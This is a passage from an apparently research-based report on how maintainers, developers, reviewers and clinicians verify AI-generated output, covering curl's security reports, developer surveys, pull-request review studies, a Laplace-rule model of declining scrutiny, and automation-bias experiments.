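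curl also signed up for Anthropic's scanner, and on 5 November an automated email delivered 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one was completely wrong: following its advice would have created the very vulnerability it warned about. Most of the real problems were ones that no user had ever run into. The 11% confirmed share is hard to compare with earlier figures, because the project had by then raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. Even so, 41 of the 45 findings described something worth fixing, and eleven of the bugs were still waiting when Stenberg wrote about them.

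In May, Stenberg projected that curl would publish at least 60 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with the 87 it confirmed in almost seven years of the bounty. curl's current disclosure policy asks reporters to explain problems briefly "in your own human voice". It also excludes minor flaws that affect only releases more than three years old.

### Why the first rules did not help with the second problem

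The disclosure question, the bans, the shaming and the end of the bounty were all meant to discourage false reports, and could do little about a large number of true ones. In 2025 a report was usually too unlikely to be real to be worth the time spent on it. By November 2026 most reports described real problems, but these often did almost no harm to users. Better verification by reporters solves the problem of false reports, but maintainers still have to decide which real problems deserve their time. The pause, the public handling and the higher threshold were all ways of making that decision.

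The expectations on reporters have changed too. Stenberg advises them to begin with a short explanation written by a human, to test whether they understand the flaw, and to include a reproducer, a script that triggers it. Writing a reproducer used to be among the hardest parts of a report, but now it takes a prompt or two. It no longer shows much effort, but it still saves the maintainers work because they can run it. A polished description was useful mainly as a sign of care, so it loses its value when AI can easily produce one.

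It is much harder to tell what caused the improvement at curl. The project ended its bounty, changed platform twice within five weeks, and then began receiving reports from people with better AI tools. Asked why the quality had changed in March, Stenberg replied as bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". His informal Mastodon poll supports this, because maintainers of more than twenty-five other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, had noticed the same trend, and curl's bounty can't explain it in all of them.

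The end of the bounty may still have reduced slop. In his weekly letter of 20 March, Stenberg reported less obvious slop than before, even though the project was back on HackerOne. But money can't fully explain the original flood. An audience member at FOSDEM said their project had never offered a bounty and had still seen reports rise by 600%. And according to HackerOne figures, reports to other projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose sharply. curl was therefore unusual even among its peers, and a project that copies its decisions may get different results.

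The higher share of confirmed reports also does not show that reporters have started checking their work, because a better model can produce a correct report for someone who never verifies it.

### What reviewers ask for before they start

Pull requests have caused curl less trouble than security reports, because about 200 automated jobs test each one before a person spends any time on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, an October 2026 survey of code reviewers, suggests that passing tests is rarely enough to satisfy them. Four researchers at the University of Saskatchewan analysed answers from 239 practitioners in 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. They recruited participants from projects where coding agents were active, other established projects, and LinkedIn. They gathered 3,873 email addresses and received 261 responses from all sources, so people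 with strong views on AI contributions may be overrepresented.

The participants rated how willing they would be to accept eight kinds of change without further explanation, assuming the automated tests had passed. They did this for human-written changes and then for AI-generated ones.

| Type of change | Likely to accept if human-written | Likely to accept if AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
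| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring that should not alter behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Concurrent operations | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login or security code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The largest gap is for restructuring, where the contributor claims that the program still does what it did before. Tests can support that claim only for the behaviour they cover, so the reviewer has to trust that someone thought about the rest. The gaps probably overstate the effect of AI authorship, as the researchers acknowledge, because the AI question always came after the human one and asked specifically about additional human explanation.

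Before reviewing an AI-authored change, 66.5% of the participants wanted tests to pass, 56.9% wanted a clear description of its purpose, and 41.8% required evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19.2% applied the same criteria regardless of who or what wrote the change. The most common reason for putting off a review was a vague or generic AI-written description, chosen by 64.9%. About half would put off reviewing a very large change that the contributor had not split up, or one that altered behaviour without adding tests.

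In written answers, some reviewers asked for evidence suited to the particular risk, such as instructions for undoing a database change. The researchers call the work left to the reviewer "reviewability debt". The change looks finished, but somebody still has to work out what it is for, whether it is safe and who will maintain it.

These answers describe what people said they would do, and the researchers did not compare them with actual reviews. Some participants did say they had changed their habits, for example by running AI-written code on their own machines or refusing to review broad changes in one pass. One had stopped writing long educational comments on what looked like unedited AI output, which saves time but also means less teaching.

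### Gates based on reputation and permission

Some projects decide who may submit before they look at the submission. Written policies much more commonly call for closing careless pull requests than for restricting newcomers, but a maintainer has to open a pull request to see that it is careless. The developers of Ghostty, a terminal program, use Vouch, a system that Ghostty's founder, Mitchell Hashimoto, released in February 2026. A newcomer first describes the intended change in their own words, and a maintainer who finds the description convincing vouches for them. The software automatically closes pull requests from anyone who hasn't been vouched for. Maintainers can also denounce people, which adds them to a public list of blocked people.

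The two lists have different weaknesses. A denounced user can return under a new name, as curl's banned reporters could. Vouching avoids this because a new account starts without permission, but it depends on a maintainer's judgement of a short message, and a vouched user can still submit poor work later. Projects can share their lists, which saves newcomers from introducing themselves to each one, but one maintainer's unfair denunciation can then follow someone to other projects.

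Since February 2026, GitHub has let maintainers turn off pull requests for a project or accept them only from designated collaborators. These settings stop unwanted changes without any work from the reviewer, but they also stop every good change from a stranger. Unlike Ghostty's system, they don't include a way for a newcomer to earn access.

None of these gates would have prevented the dispute at Node.js, which makes software for running JavaScript outside a web browser. In January 2026 Matteo Collina, a member of the project's technical steering committee, submitted a pull request of about 19,000 lines. He disclosed that he had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, heavily and said he had reviewed every change himself. Another longtime contributor, Fedor Indutny, responded with a petition to keep AI-generated code out of the core of Node.js. One of its arguments was that reviewers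 should not need a paid AI subscription to reproduce what they are reviewing.

Collina was known, accountable and open about using AI, so he met the conditions most policies set, but the size of his change was still a problem. At an illustrative pace of 300 lines an hour, one careful reading would take 63 hours. A human author would have needed far longer to write that much, and colleagues could have reviewed it in stages. Projects could address this without banning AI by limiting the size of changes or requiring agreement on large ones beforehand. Either rule would apply equally to huge changes written by hand.

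### Protecting reviewers without losing newcomers

Strict gates can turn away future maintainers, who also begin as strangers. Earlier research cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* found that casual contributors were 49% of contributors to popular GitHub projects but made less than 2% of the changes, so the loss from turning them away is easy to underestimate. In another study the paper cites, about 30% of surveyed people whose pull requests had failed said the experience demotivated them or discouraged them from trying again.

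Newcomers already seem to be finding it harder to get their changes accepted. Afroz and colleagues studied 294 projects and estimated that they accepted changes from one-time contributors at a rate 18% lower than they otherwise would have. The cause could be more defensive maintainers, worse submissions, or both.

The survey suggests a less burdensome way to screen newcomers. 82% of the participants valued a professional response to initial feedback and 81% valued evidence of testing, while only 23% gave much weight to an active GitHub profile and 21% to a stated wish to stay involved. When they suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI output and would not stay around, 56% would ask the person to show that they understood the change, and only 13% would close apparently unedited AI output. A newcomer can meet these conditions without knowing anyone in the project. Somebody still has to read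 the answers, so a short explanation before the newcomer submits code is a better first test than a long exchange afterwards.

Gates based on reputation work better for patches than for security reports. Users usually lose little when a project turns away a stranger's new feature, but if it turns away a stranger's report of a real flaw, the flaw remains. Most of curl's reports come from people who have never submitted anything to it before.

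## What practitioners say about checking and what the answers can show

When someone checks AI output and finds nothing wrong, the check usually leaves no record, so the obvious way to learn how often people check is to ask them. Several organisations have asked software developers, and the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

### Sonar's two headline figures

Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 people around the world in October 2025. All of them had used AI at work in the past year and either wrote code or managed developers. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 96% of developers said they don't fully trust AI-generated code to be correct, but only 48% said they always check it before committing it (recording the change in the project's history). Developers who don't always check may still check often, so these figures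 don't show that half of all developers distrust the code and use it unchecked.

The figures come from two statements that people rated on a five-point scale. The first was "I trust that AI code is functionally correct". Only 4% completely agreed, and the other 96% includes people who somewhat agreed or had no view. Not fully trusting code is a very mild form of doubt, and many careful programmers would say the same of a colleague's work or their own.

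The second statement was "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it". A developer who skipped checking one trivial change in fifty could not honestly agree completely. 48% of respondents completely agreed, 27% somewhat agreed, 11% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 14% disagreed. In a separate question, 95% reported putting at least some effort into reviewing, testing and correcting AI output. Sonar counted only complete agreement with each statement, which produced the highest possible figure for distrust and the lowest possible figure for checking.

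The survey answers don't show what share of code people check. Suppose that those who completely agreed check every change, and that the other groups, in descending order of agreement, check 90%, 50%, 25% and none of theirs. If everyone makes the same number of changes, people check about 81% of them. But if people overstated their checking somewhat, and the true rates are 80%, 50%, 30%, 10% and none, the same answers would mean that people check only about 56%.

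The statement also doesn't specify what the code is for. Among the respondents, 88% said their teams used AI for prototypes and experiments, and 58% for business-critical services. Skipping the check on a throwaway prototype may be sensible, because little is lost if it fails. A developer who does that would give the same answer as one who skips the check on a payment system, where a failure could do much more harm.

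Sonar's third well-known figure is that 38% of developers find reviewing AI-generated code more work than reviewing code by human colleagues. A less quoted figure is that 27% find it less work. One reason for the extra effort may be that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, as 61% agreed.

Sonar has a commercial interest in these results. The report includes a chapter presenting its product, SonarQube, as "the essential verification layer for AI code". It also says SonarQube users report better effects from AI on code quality and defects than non-users do, but companies that buy a checking tool may have been more careful to begin with. These concerns don't make the percentages wrong, but they are a good reason to read the survey questions before relying on the headline figures.

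### What changed at Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a much larger annual survey. In July 2025 it announced its results under the title *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low*. A year later, *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reported that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year".

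Most of that increase comes from a new question. According to Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 32.7% of respondents trusted the accuracy of AI output and 45.7% distrusted it. The 31% may be a mix-up, since it matches the share who distrusted AI in 2024, according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025). In 2026, respondents instead chose the situation in which they trusted AI. The most common answer, chosen by 48.0%, was when they could easily verify the output. Another 16.3% trusted it only for low-risk tasks, and 16.3% trusted it for many tasks but not for important decisions. Only 6.6% trusted it even for important decisions, and 12.3% did not trust it for most work.

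A developer who somewhat distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could choose the most popular answer in 2026, relying on AI only after verifying its output, without having changed their mind. That answer is close to what most people would call distrust. It also doesn't show whether the developer verifies anything.

Other comparisons between the two years are safer, but none is clean.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Problem with the comparison |
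|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable towards AI tools | 59.7% | 62.0% | The answer options changed slightly |
| Very favourable | 22.9% | 31.6% | The next option down changed from "favourable" to "somewhat favourable" |
| Daily use | 60% of AI users | 73% of people using coding assistants or agents | The groups differ |
| Use of AI agents | 31% of all respondents | 66% of AI users | The groups differ, and the 2026 figure concerns coding agents |
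| Some trust in AI output | 32.7% | 87.2% | The question is different |

The growth in agent use is probably real because the difference is so large, although some of it may come from people counting GitHub Copilot as an agent. The growth matters for checking because an agent can change many files at once, whereas earlier tools mostly suggested a few lines that the programmer read while accepting them. Developers still keep AI away from some risky work. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI used it to write code in areas they knew well, and only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

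The sample also changed, as responses fell from over 49,000 to 30,903 and fewer than half of the 2026 respondents answered the trust question. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that people choose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's own channels, and that the question about AI use was reworded in 2026. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest, since it licenses its answers to companies, which it markets as verified knowledge that makes AI more trustworthy.

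People may value citations without opening them. In 2026, 93% of respondents considered it at least somewhat important that AI cite its sources, and Stack Overflow presented this as how people verify AI's answers. But only 16% said they were visiting Stack Overflow more often to check the source of an AI answer, a smaller share than the year before, though they may have checked elsewhere.

### DORA's missing edition

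The third regular survey, run by DORA, has no 2026 edition. DORA is a research programme at Google Cloud that has studied software teams for more than a decade, and it surveyed nearly 5,000 people in 2025 (Salva, 2025, *How are developers using AI?*). TechTarget (2025) reported that AI adoption among them had risen from 76% to 90% in a year, and that AI use was still associated with less stable software. In December 2025 DORA told readers to expect another survey (DORA, 2025), but in early September 2026 it announced that there would be none (Circei, 2026, *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*). The team wanted to do more qualitative and observational research, and to work faster than an annual survey allows.

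Watching people review code may well reveal more about checking than another questionnaire would. But showing whether habits are changing requires asking similar people the same questions every year. DORA stopped its annual survey in the same year that Stack Overflow rewrote its trust question.

### Reviewers on human and AI pull requests

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked more specific questions about pull requests. They drew on the same 239 practitioners as *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. Each participant answered matched questions about human-written and AI-written changes. This controls for some differences between participants, because a reviewer who is suspicious by nature will be suspicious in both sets of answers.

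| What reviewers reported | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| *How they verify complicated logic* | | |
| Ask for clarification | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| Simulate the code mentally | 56.4% | 46.2% |
| Run or inspect tests | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite part of the logic themselves | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| *What most often convinces them to approve* | | |
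| Tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Being able to reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| *What they do about remaining uncertainty* | | |
| Block the change until somebody resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Reviewers reported asking for clarification less often. Among the activities that take up their time, they ranked running the code themselves higher and understanding the description lower. This shift makes sense if the person who submitted the change can't explain it or passes the question to a model. One participant wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

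More reviewers run or inspect tests for AI-written code, but fewer accept them as sufficient, probably because the AI often writes the tests as well. A misreading of the task may then appear in both the code and the tests, in which case the tests will pass. Some participants complained of superficial AI-generated tests. Running the tests is still worthwhile because a failure is informative.

It is harder to explain why more reviewers want to reason through the critical cases of AI-written code while fewer report simulating it mentally. The first question allowed one answer and the second allowed several, and participants may have understood the phrases differently. A survey that asked only one of these questions would have given a different impression of how much reviewers rely on their own thinking.

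The paper's figure for stricter scrutiny is also hard to interpret because it has no baseline. Asked how they verify complicated logic in AI-written changes, 50.9% of participants selected an option saying that they apply stricter scrutiny than to human-written code, but the questions about human-written changes had no equivalent option. Participants reported about the same average number of checks for both, 3.03 for human-written changes and 2.90 for AI-written ones. Nearly half selected the same number for each, and more people selected fewer for AI-written changes than selected more. "Stricter" therefore seems to mean different checks, or the same ones done more carefully, which the number of checks would not show.

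Of the 225 people who answered an open question about what makes AI-written changes more difficult to approve, 70.2% described them as harder, while only 38% of Sonar's respondents found AI code more work to review. These results appear to conflict, but the open question was worded as if AI-written changes were harder to approve. Many participants also review changes from strangers in open-source projects, where it is harder to find out what the author intended. Missing project context was the most common complaint, appearing in 40.5% of the answers that called AI-written changes harder to approve.

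### Evidence from experiments

Rahman and colleagues cite three experiments on whether people treat code differently when they believe a machine wrote it. In the largest, Singh and colleagues showed 385 developers short code revisions, randomly labelled as written by a human or by AI, and asked whether they would accept them. The label had no statistically supported effect, but complexity did, with developers accepting more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

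A smaller study by Tang and colleagues, with 28 participants, found that people who knew a language model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of validation. In the third study, 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when the changes were labeled as machine-written, but the machine was an older automated repair tool.

The Singh result is a reason to doubt the 61.1% of reviewers who told Rahman and colleagues that they require more evidence for AI-written changes, but it doesn't refute them. A label on a short revision gives a developer little information, whereas a real pull request comes with a contributor's history and a description, and may or may not have someone to question. Reviewers may be responding to those differences more than to AI authorship itself. Still, if half of all reviewers applied much stricter standards whenever they saw the word "AI", an experiment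 with 385 people should probably have detected some effect.

### Lawyers' accounts of their own checking

The surveys of lawyers discussed so far measure how many use AI, but not how many of them read the cases it cites. The most detailed accounts of checking come from lawyers whom courts had already caught, and they had strong reasons to present themselves well.

Practitioners' accounts of how they check AI output can change under questioning, as Steven Schwartz's did in *Mata v. Avianca*, and no judge questions survey respondents. But anonymous respondents have less reason to lie, because they don't have to fear sanctions. When an honest answer can count against them, as it did for people reporting flaws to curl, people soon stop admitting that they used AI.

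### How self-reports go wrong

People tend to give answers that make them look good. Professionals are supposed to check their work, so they probably overstate how often they do it. Distrust of AI is also respectable among programmers, so admitting to complete trust might seem naive. Sonar's agree-or-disagree format adds another problem, because some people agree with statements largely regardless of their content. Rahman and colleagues avoided that format for this reason, and let respondents report no difference between human and AI changes. Those precautions help with careless answers, but respondents may still answer in ways that make them look careful.

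People also mean different things by "checking". One developer may read every changed line, another may run the tests and glance at the result, and a third may ask a second model for a review. All three could say that they always check. AI review is fairly common, since 55% of Sonar's respondents reported that their teams used AI for code review, and 75% used it to generate tests. The same ambiguity exists in law, where checking a citation can mean looking up the case or reading it.

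The meaning of an answer can also change over time. Sonar's respondents estimated that 42% of the code they committed was generated or significantly assisted by AI, up from 6% in 2023, and expected 65% by 2027. A developer who truthfully reports always checking in both 2023 and 2027 may spend far less time on each line in 2027.

Even honest people with a clear definition can misjudge how well they check. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues, 47 people worked on security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more confident that it was secure. If asked whether they had checked properly, they would have given reassuring but wrong answers. Records of reviewers' actions avoid this problem, and the repository studies that Rahman and colleagues summarise found that many agent-written pull requests receive no human review.

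These weaknesses matter less if the aim is to learn what people think they ought to do. If developers exaggerate their checking because they expect disapproval otherwise, the exaggeration is evidence of an injunctive norm. Finnemore and Sikkink's test is similar because it uses people's justifications as evidence. By that standard, the surveys are fairly good evidence that developers believe AI code needs checking. There is evidently room for exceptions, though, because about half of Sonar's respondents were willing to say they don't always check.

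### What people believe about their colleagues

Bicchieri argues that whether people follow a norm depends partly on what they think others do, but practitioners see little of one another's checking. A developer sees the bug a colleague missed, but not the twenty that colleague caught before sharing the code. Developers would therefore underestimate how careful their colleagues are if they judged by visible failures, and overestimate it if they judged by what colleagues say in meetings or by the team's written policy.

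Suppose everyone on a team is willing to check AI output as long as they believe at least 60% of the others do, and 75% currently check. If a few embarrassing bugs lead people to believe that only 50% check, they will all stop, and the true figure will fall to zero. Social psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group misjudge what the others think or do.

News coverage of surveys can feed such beliefs. In November 2026, TechRadar published Cawley's (2026) article *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code*. The word "admit" makes an ordinary practice sound like misconduct, although most open-source policies on AI allow it if the contributor has reviewed the code. According to the rest of the headline, verification "has not kept pace". A developer who reads this, or hears that only 48% of developers always check, may conclude that skipping the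 check is normal. Such headlines might then lead more developers to skip it, just as litter already on the ground in Cialdini and colleagues' car park led more people to litter.

None of the survey questions discussed here measures this kind of misjudgement. Sonar's statement about checking concerns the respondent's own code, Stack Overflow asked about the respondent's own trust, and Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers about their own practice. To measure it, researchers could ask everyone on a team what share of AI-written changes they read in full before submitting them, and what share they think their colleagues read. If the average guess about colleagues were well below the average self-report, people would be either underestimating one another or overstating their own diligence. To tell which, researchers would need a record of what each person opened and for how long.

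## Why scrutiny falls as reviewers gain experience

GitHub stores what reviewers decided, when they decided it, and what they wrote, but not how long they spent reading. Researchers can use these records to follow the same people over months without relying on self-reports. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI coding agents in 2025, and found that they approved more and commented less as they gained experience.

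One possible explanation is habituation, which can happen even if the risk has not fallen. Another is calibrated trust, where reviewers check less because the agents' code has become more reliable. The reviewers may also have had too much to read. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits best. They have good evidence that behaviour changed, but much weaker evidence of why.

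### What reviewers did over seven months

The reviews come from AIDev, a dataset of agents' pull requests to GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Yu and colleagues selected the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests and split each person's reviews, 11,429 in total, into an earlier and a later half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change.

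The researchers also sorted the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience. From the least experienced group to the most, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell 22%, from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79.

The difference between the two halves is the safer measure of how much people changed. The researchers appear to have formed the ten groups by ranking reviews by how many the reviewer had already done. If so, a reviewer with the median 17 reviews would have none in the last group, and part of the 14.5-point rise would come from comparing everyone with the most prolific reviewers.

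If reviewers had become more lenient in general, the share of reviews that were approvals should have risen for human-written changes too. To check this, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, approvals made up 30.7% of reviews for agents' changes and 37.8% for human-written ones. By June, the share for human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the share for agents' changes.

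### Other explanations for the same figures

Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, which they acknowledge as a crucial limitation. The four agents they analysed individually all received updates during 2025, and if those updates reduced errors, reviewers should have approved more pull requests. Among people who reviewed several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for three of them, between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points. The researchers take this as a sign that the reviewers had changed rather than any one agent, but the same result could occur if all three agents improved over the same months. The median size of a pull request also stayed flat, so reviewers weren't simply getting shorter changes, but size doesn't show whether code is correct.

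They also tried to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time by fitting a statistical model to each reviewer's history. On average, experience predicted approval and the date did not. But each reviewer's experience increases with the date, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so the models had little information to separate the two effects.

The drop in comments is weaker evidence of falling scrutiny than it looks, because reviewers usually comment when they want something changed, so approvals tend to carry fewer comments than other reviews. Suppose approvals never had inline comments and all other reviews averaged 1.4. When approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, the overall average would fall from 1.01 to 0.81, which is almost the whole observed decline, even if nobody had become less thorough. Some approvals do carry comments, so the real effect must be smaller.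 Comparing early approvals with late ones would show how much of the decline remains, but Yu and colleagues don't report this. The same problem affects their finding that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

The share of reviews that are approvals also depends on the number of rounds, because a reviewer can submit several reviews of one pull request. If every change gets two rounds of comments before approval, a third of the reviews are approvals. If half of the changes then need only one round of comments, the share rises to 40%, even though reviewers still approve every change in the end. Better first drafts from the agents or less demanding reviewers could cause this rise.

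The median time between the opening of a pull request and a review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues suggest that changes spent longer in the queue while reviewers spent less time inspecting them. A longer queue is plausible, but the data don't show whether inspection time fell, because a review that arrives after 13 hours may have taken five minutes or an hour.

The comparison with human-written changes is the best argument against a general decline in standards, but it has limitations. If maintainers began giving routine tasks to agents and keeping the difficult ones for people, approvals would rise for agents' changes and fall for human-written ones without any change in scrutiny. The comparison also covers groups of reviewers rather than individuals, because too few individuals reviewed enough changes of both kinds in both periods.

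A later study of the same data, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), started from the idea that bored reviewers would put less effort into their comments before they began approving more changes. Word statistics for the whole group did not show this. That is only slight evidence against habituation, because half of the comments had 11 words or fewer to begin with, and about a quarter five or fewer. The study also describes approval of human-written changes as showing no clear trend, rather than falling.

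In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to study how 32 practitioners reviewed four short Python files, all written by people before ChatGPT existed. Each participant saw some passages labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool, while other participants saw the same passages without the label. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code. Their eyes moved across labelled and unlabelled code in jumps of about the same length, which suggests they were equally thorough with both. Yet 20 of the 32 said they had judged both kinds of code by the same criteria.

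The experiment suggests that reviewers don't start out careless about AI code. It lasted an hour, so it can't show whether they would still pay extra attention after months of reviewing agents' pull requests. Repeating it with the same people at that point would test habituation far more directly than counting their comments.

### Comments per line in AI projects

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose testing whether researchers understand AI-written work. To support the proposal, they measured review in 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026.

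Most changes still got a human review. In June 2026, somebody other than the author had reviewed 78.8% of merged changes with no detected AI and 71.2% of those with traces of it. The gap came from a few busy projects. When the researchers weighted each repository by core contributors instead of pull requests, the figures were 78.2% and 78.1%. A typical contributor therefore worked in a project that reviewed both kinds of change about equally often.

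Reviewers' comments changed much more. Among human-reviewed changes, inline comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate for changes with detected AI, and to 46% for the others. The monthly totals that Bodkin and colleagues publish also let readers calculate the average length of a reviewed change and the number of comments on it.

| Reviewed and merged changes | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
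|---|---|---|---|
| Average lines changed | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Inline comments per change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Inline comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

Comments per change fell by about a quarter, almost the same amount whether or not AI was detected. The rest of the decline came from changes getting longer. Some of the extra length may not need much reading, since the line counts include generated files and code copied from other projects. But if a 772-line change gets no more comments than a 603-line one, and fewer than a 366-line change used to get, reviewers are probably giving each line less thought.

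The decline in scrutiny of changes with no detected AI use is harder to attribute to reviewers getting used to AI. Some of those changes were probably AI-written, because several tools leave no trace and some ways of merging code erase the traces left by others. Rising workload may also explain the decline. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code per quarter in spring 2026 than in early 2024, and reviewers' working days did not get longer to match.

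Review was rarest for what Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators, accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. The share of their changes that got a human review fell from about half in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026. Among repositories active throughout the study, it was still 44% that month, so much of the fall came from projects that were new or had been less active. The researchers identified these accounts by volume alone and did not check whether they used AI. They also didn't follow individual reviewers, so the study can't show whether any particular person became less careful.

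### How a clean record lowers the value of a check

A reviewer can have good reasons to check less. Every review that finds nothing lowers the reviewer's estimate of p, the chance of a fault in the rule p × q × L > c. Suppose the reviewer starts with no knowledge of an agent, so that every fault rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. After n clean reviews in a row, the estimated chance that the next change is faulty is given by a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession:

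**1 / (n + 2)**

In this example, the reviewer estimates the chance of a fault at 10% after 8 clean reviews and 2% after 48. If a check costs $30 of the reviewer's time and finds 70% of faults, and each missed fault costs $1,000, the expected benefit of checking falls from 0.10 × 0.7 × $1,000 = $70 to 0.02 × 0.7 × $1,000 = $14. After 22 clean reviews, the check costs more than it is expected to save. Scrutiny falls here because the reviewer has updated on the evidence, not because of boredom or laziness.

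But the estimate is too low, because the reviewer has counted missed faults as clean changes. If the check finds 70% of faults, the correct estimate after n clean reviews is roughly 1 / (0.7 × (n + 2)), or 2.9% after 48. The check then remains worthwhile until the 32nd clean review rather than the 22nd.

The error grows if the reviewer reads faster as confidence builds. Suppose each review is a skim that finds only one fault in five. Then 48 clean skims justify an estimated fault rate of about 10%, but a reviewer who treats them as thorough checks will still estimate 2%.

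Reviewers may also stop checking because of luck. If 6% of the agent's changes are really faulty, each check is worth $42 and the reviewer should keep going, but there is a 39% chance that the first 22 checks will find nothing. A reviewer who then stops won't learn about the faults that would correct the estimate unless users report them, and those reports may go to somebody else. Thoroughly checking a random tenth of later changes would cost an average of $3 per change and continue to provide some evidence. An update to the agent also makes the old record less relevant, so the reviewer should become more cautious after one.

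### Automation bias

Unlike habituation, automation bias can affect people the first time they use a system. Much of the early research involved pilots. In *Automation Bias*, a study from the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had individual pilots of highly automated aircraft fly scenarios in which they could miss a problem because the automation had not flagged it, or follow an automated cue that was wrong.

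Telling some of the pilots that they would be held accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Bodkin and colleagues cite this line of research as evidence that accountability increases verification. The study of pilots supports a narrower claim, because the researchers found the association only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more. A signature or a written policy can impose accountability without making people feel accountable. Pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had never appeared, which is another reason to be cautious about people's accounts of their own checking.

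*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, reports that people become complacent about an automated task when other tasks compete for their attention, and that practice alone does not eliminate this complacency. A maintainer with a queue of pull requests to review and their own code to write faces similar competing demands.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which people follow the machine without checking easily available evidence, from a strong form, in which they follow it despite knowing of contrary evidence. A reviewer who approves a change without opening it shows the weak form. A reviewer who notices that the change mishandles an empty list but approves it anyway because the agent is usually right shows the strong form. Requiring people to read more would help only the first reviewer.

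Most recent experiments come from medicine, where researchers can compare a professional's answer with a known diagnosis. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received correct advice throughout, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a 14-point difference after statistical adjustment. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

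The trial had no group without AI, so its 14-point difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the lost benefit of right advice. It doesn't show that physicians did worse than they would have alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline. Wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline, while correct advice greatly improved the chance of a right decision.

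An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is closer to the situation of a reviewer with a long clean record. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

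Laplace's rule would give a fault rate of about 8% after ten correct suggestions, but the actual rate in the next 40 was 30%. Some trust was reasonable at first. Accepting so many wrong suggestions is harder to justify, because the readers could see the images themselves. The experiment did not include readers who skipped the first ten cases, so it can't show how much the ten correct suggestions contributed to this acceptance.

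Effort also affects whether people correct a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably. In code review, a reviewer can approve a change with one click but has to write an explanation and read the next version if they object.

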